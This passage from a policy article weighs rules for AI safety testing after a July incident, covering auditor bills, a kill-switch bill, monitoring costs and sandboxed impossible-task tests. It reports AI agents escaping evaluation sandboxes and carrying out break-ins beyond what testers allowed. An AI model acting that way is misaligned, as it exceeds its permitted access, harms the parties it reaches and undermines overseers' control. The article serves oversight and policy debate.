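As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither proposal alone would have placed an auditor in OpenAI's evaluations in July. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent than private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. A government assessor would also have less reason than METR to worry about whether developers will invite it to do future evaluations.

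Other official action would have done less to prevent the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which is conducting an inquiry into AI companies, can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't approve tests in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or restrict their models, but OpenAI could already have shut its agents down in July and didn't know it needed to.

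Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until outside parties approve its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it is open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. An order limited to ChatGPT might not have covered an internal research model taking a hacking test.

On December 1, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. It did not say how the standards would be enforced. Whether they would have applied in July depends on whether they cover models a company never plans to release.

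### Would strict rules reduce safety testing?

Developers use evaluations to learn what safeguards a model needs, so rules that discourage testing could make released models more dangerous. Small testers may not be able to afford hardened sandboxes and constant monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic's pause also left its unreleased models without outside hacking tests for several weeks.

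These costs seem bearable if the developer pays them, because it wants to build and sell the model. Anthropic resumed its outside tests within weeks, under rules that mostly limit what an agent can reach and leave testers free to measure its skill. Developers would also gain little by skipping evaluations if the same rules applied to training. An escape can take up far more time than a check beforehand. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

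Lahav and UK AISI make the more specific objection that the best way to test some models' hacking ability may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Anthropic's rules already allow this if the tester can reliably stop a model that oversteps. In July, AISI had no monitoring that could do this, so the rules would have delayed its test until it did.

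Liability could also discourage developers from looking for past incidents. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because it searched for them. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for developers that report promptly, while still requiring them to compensate victims.

A blanket ban on impossible tasks would rule out some useful tests. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as this year's. It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it gets stuck. Regulators should allow such tasks in a sealed environment where the agent can't reach anyone else.
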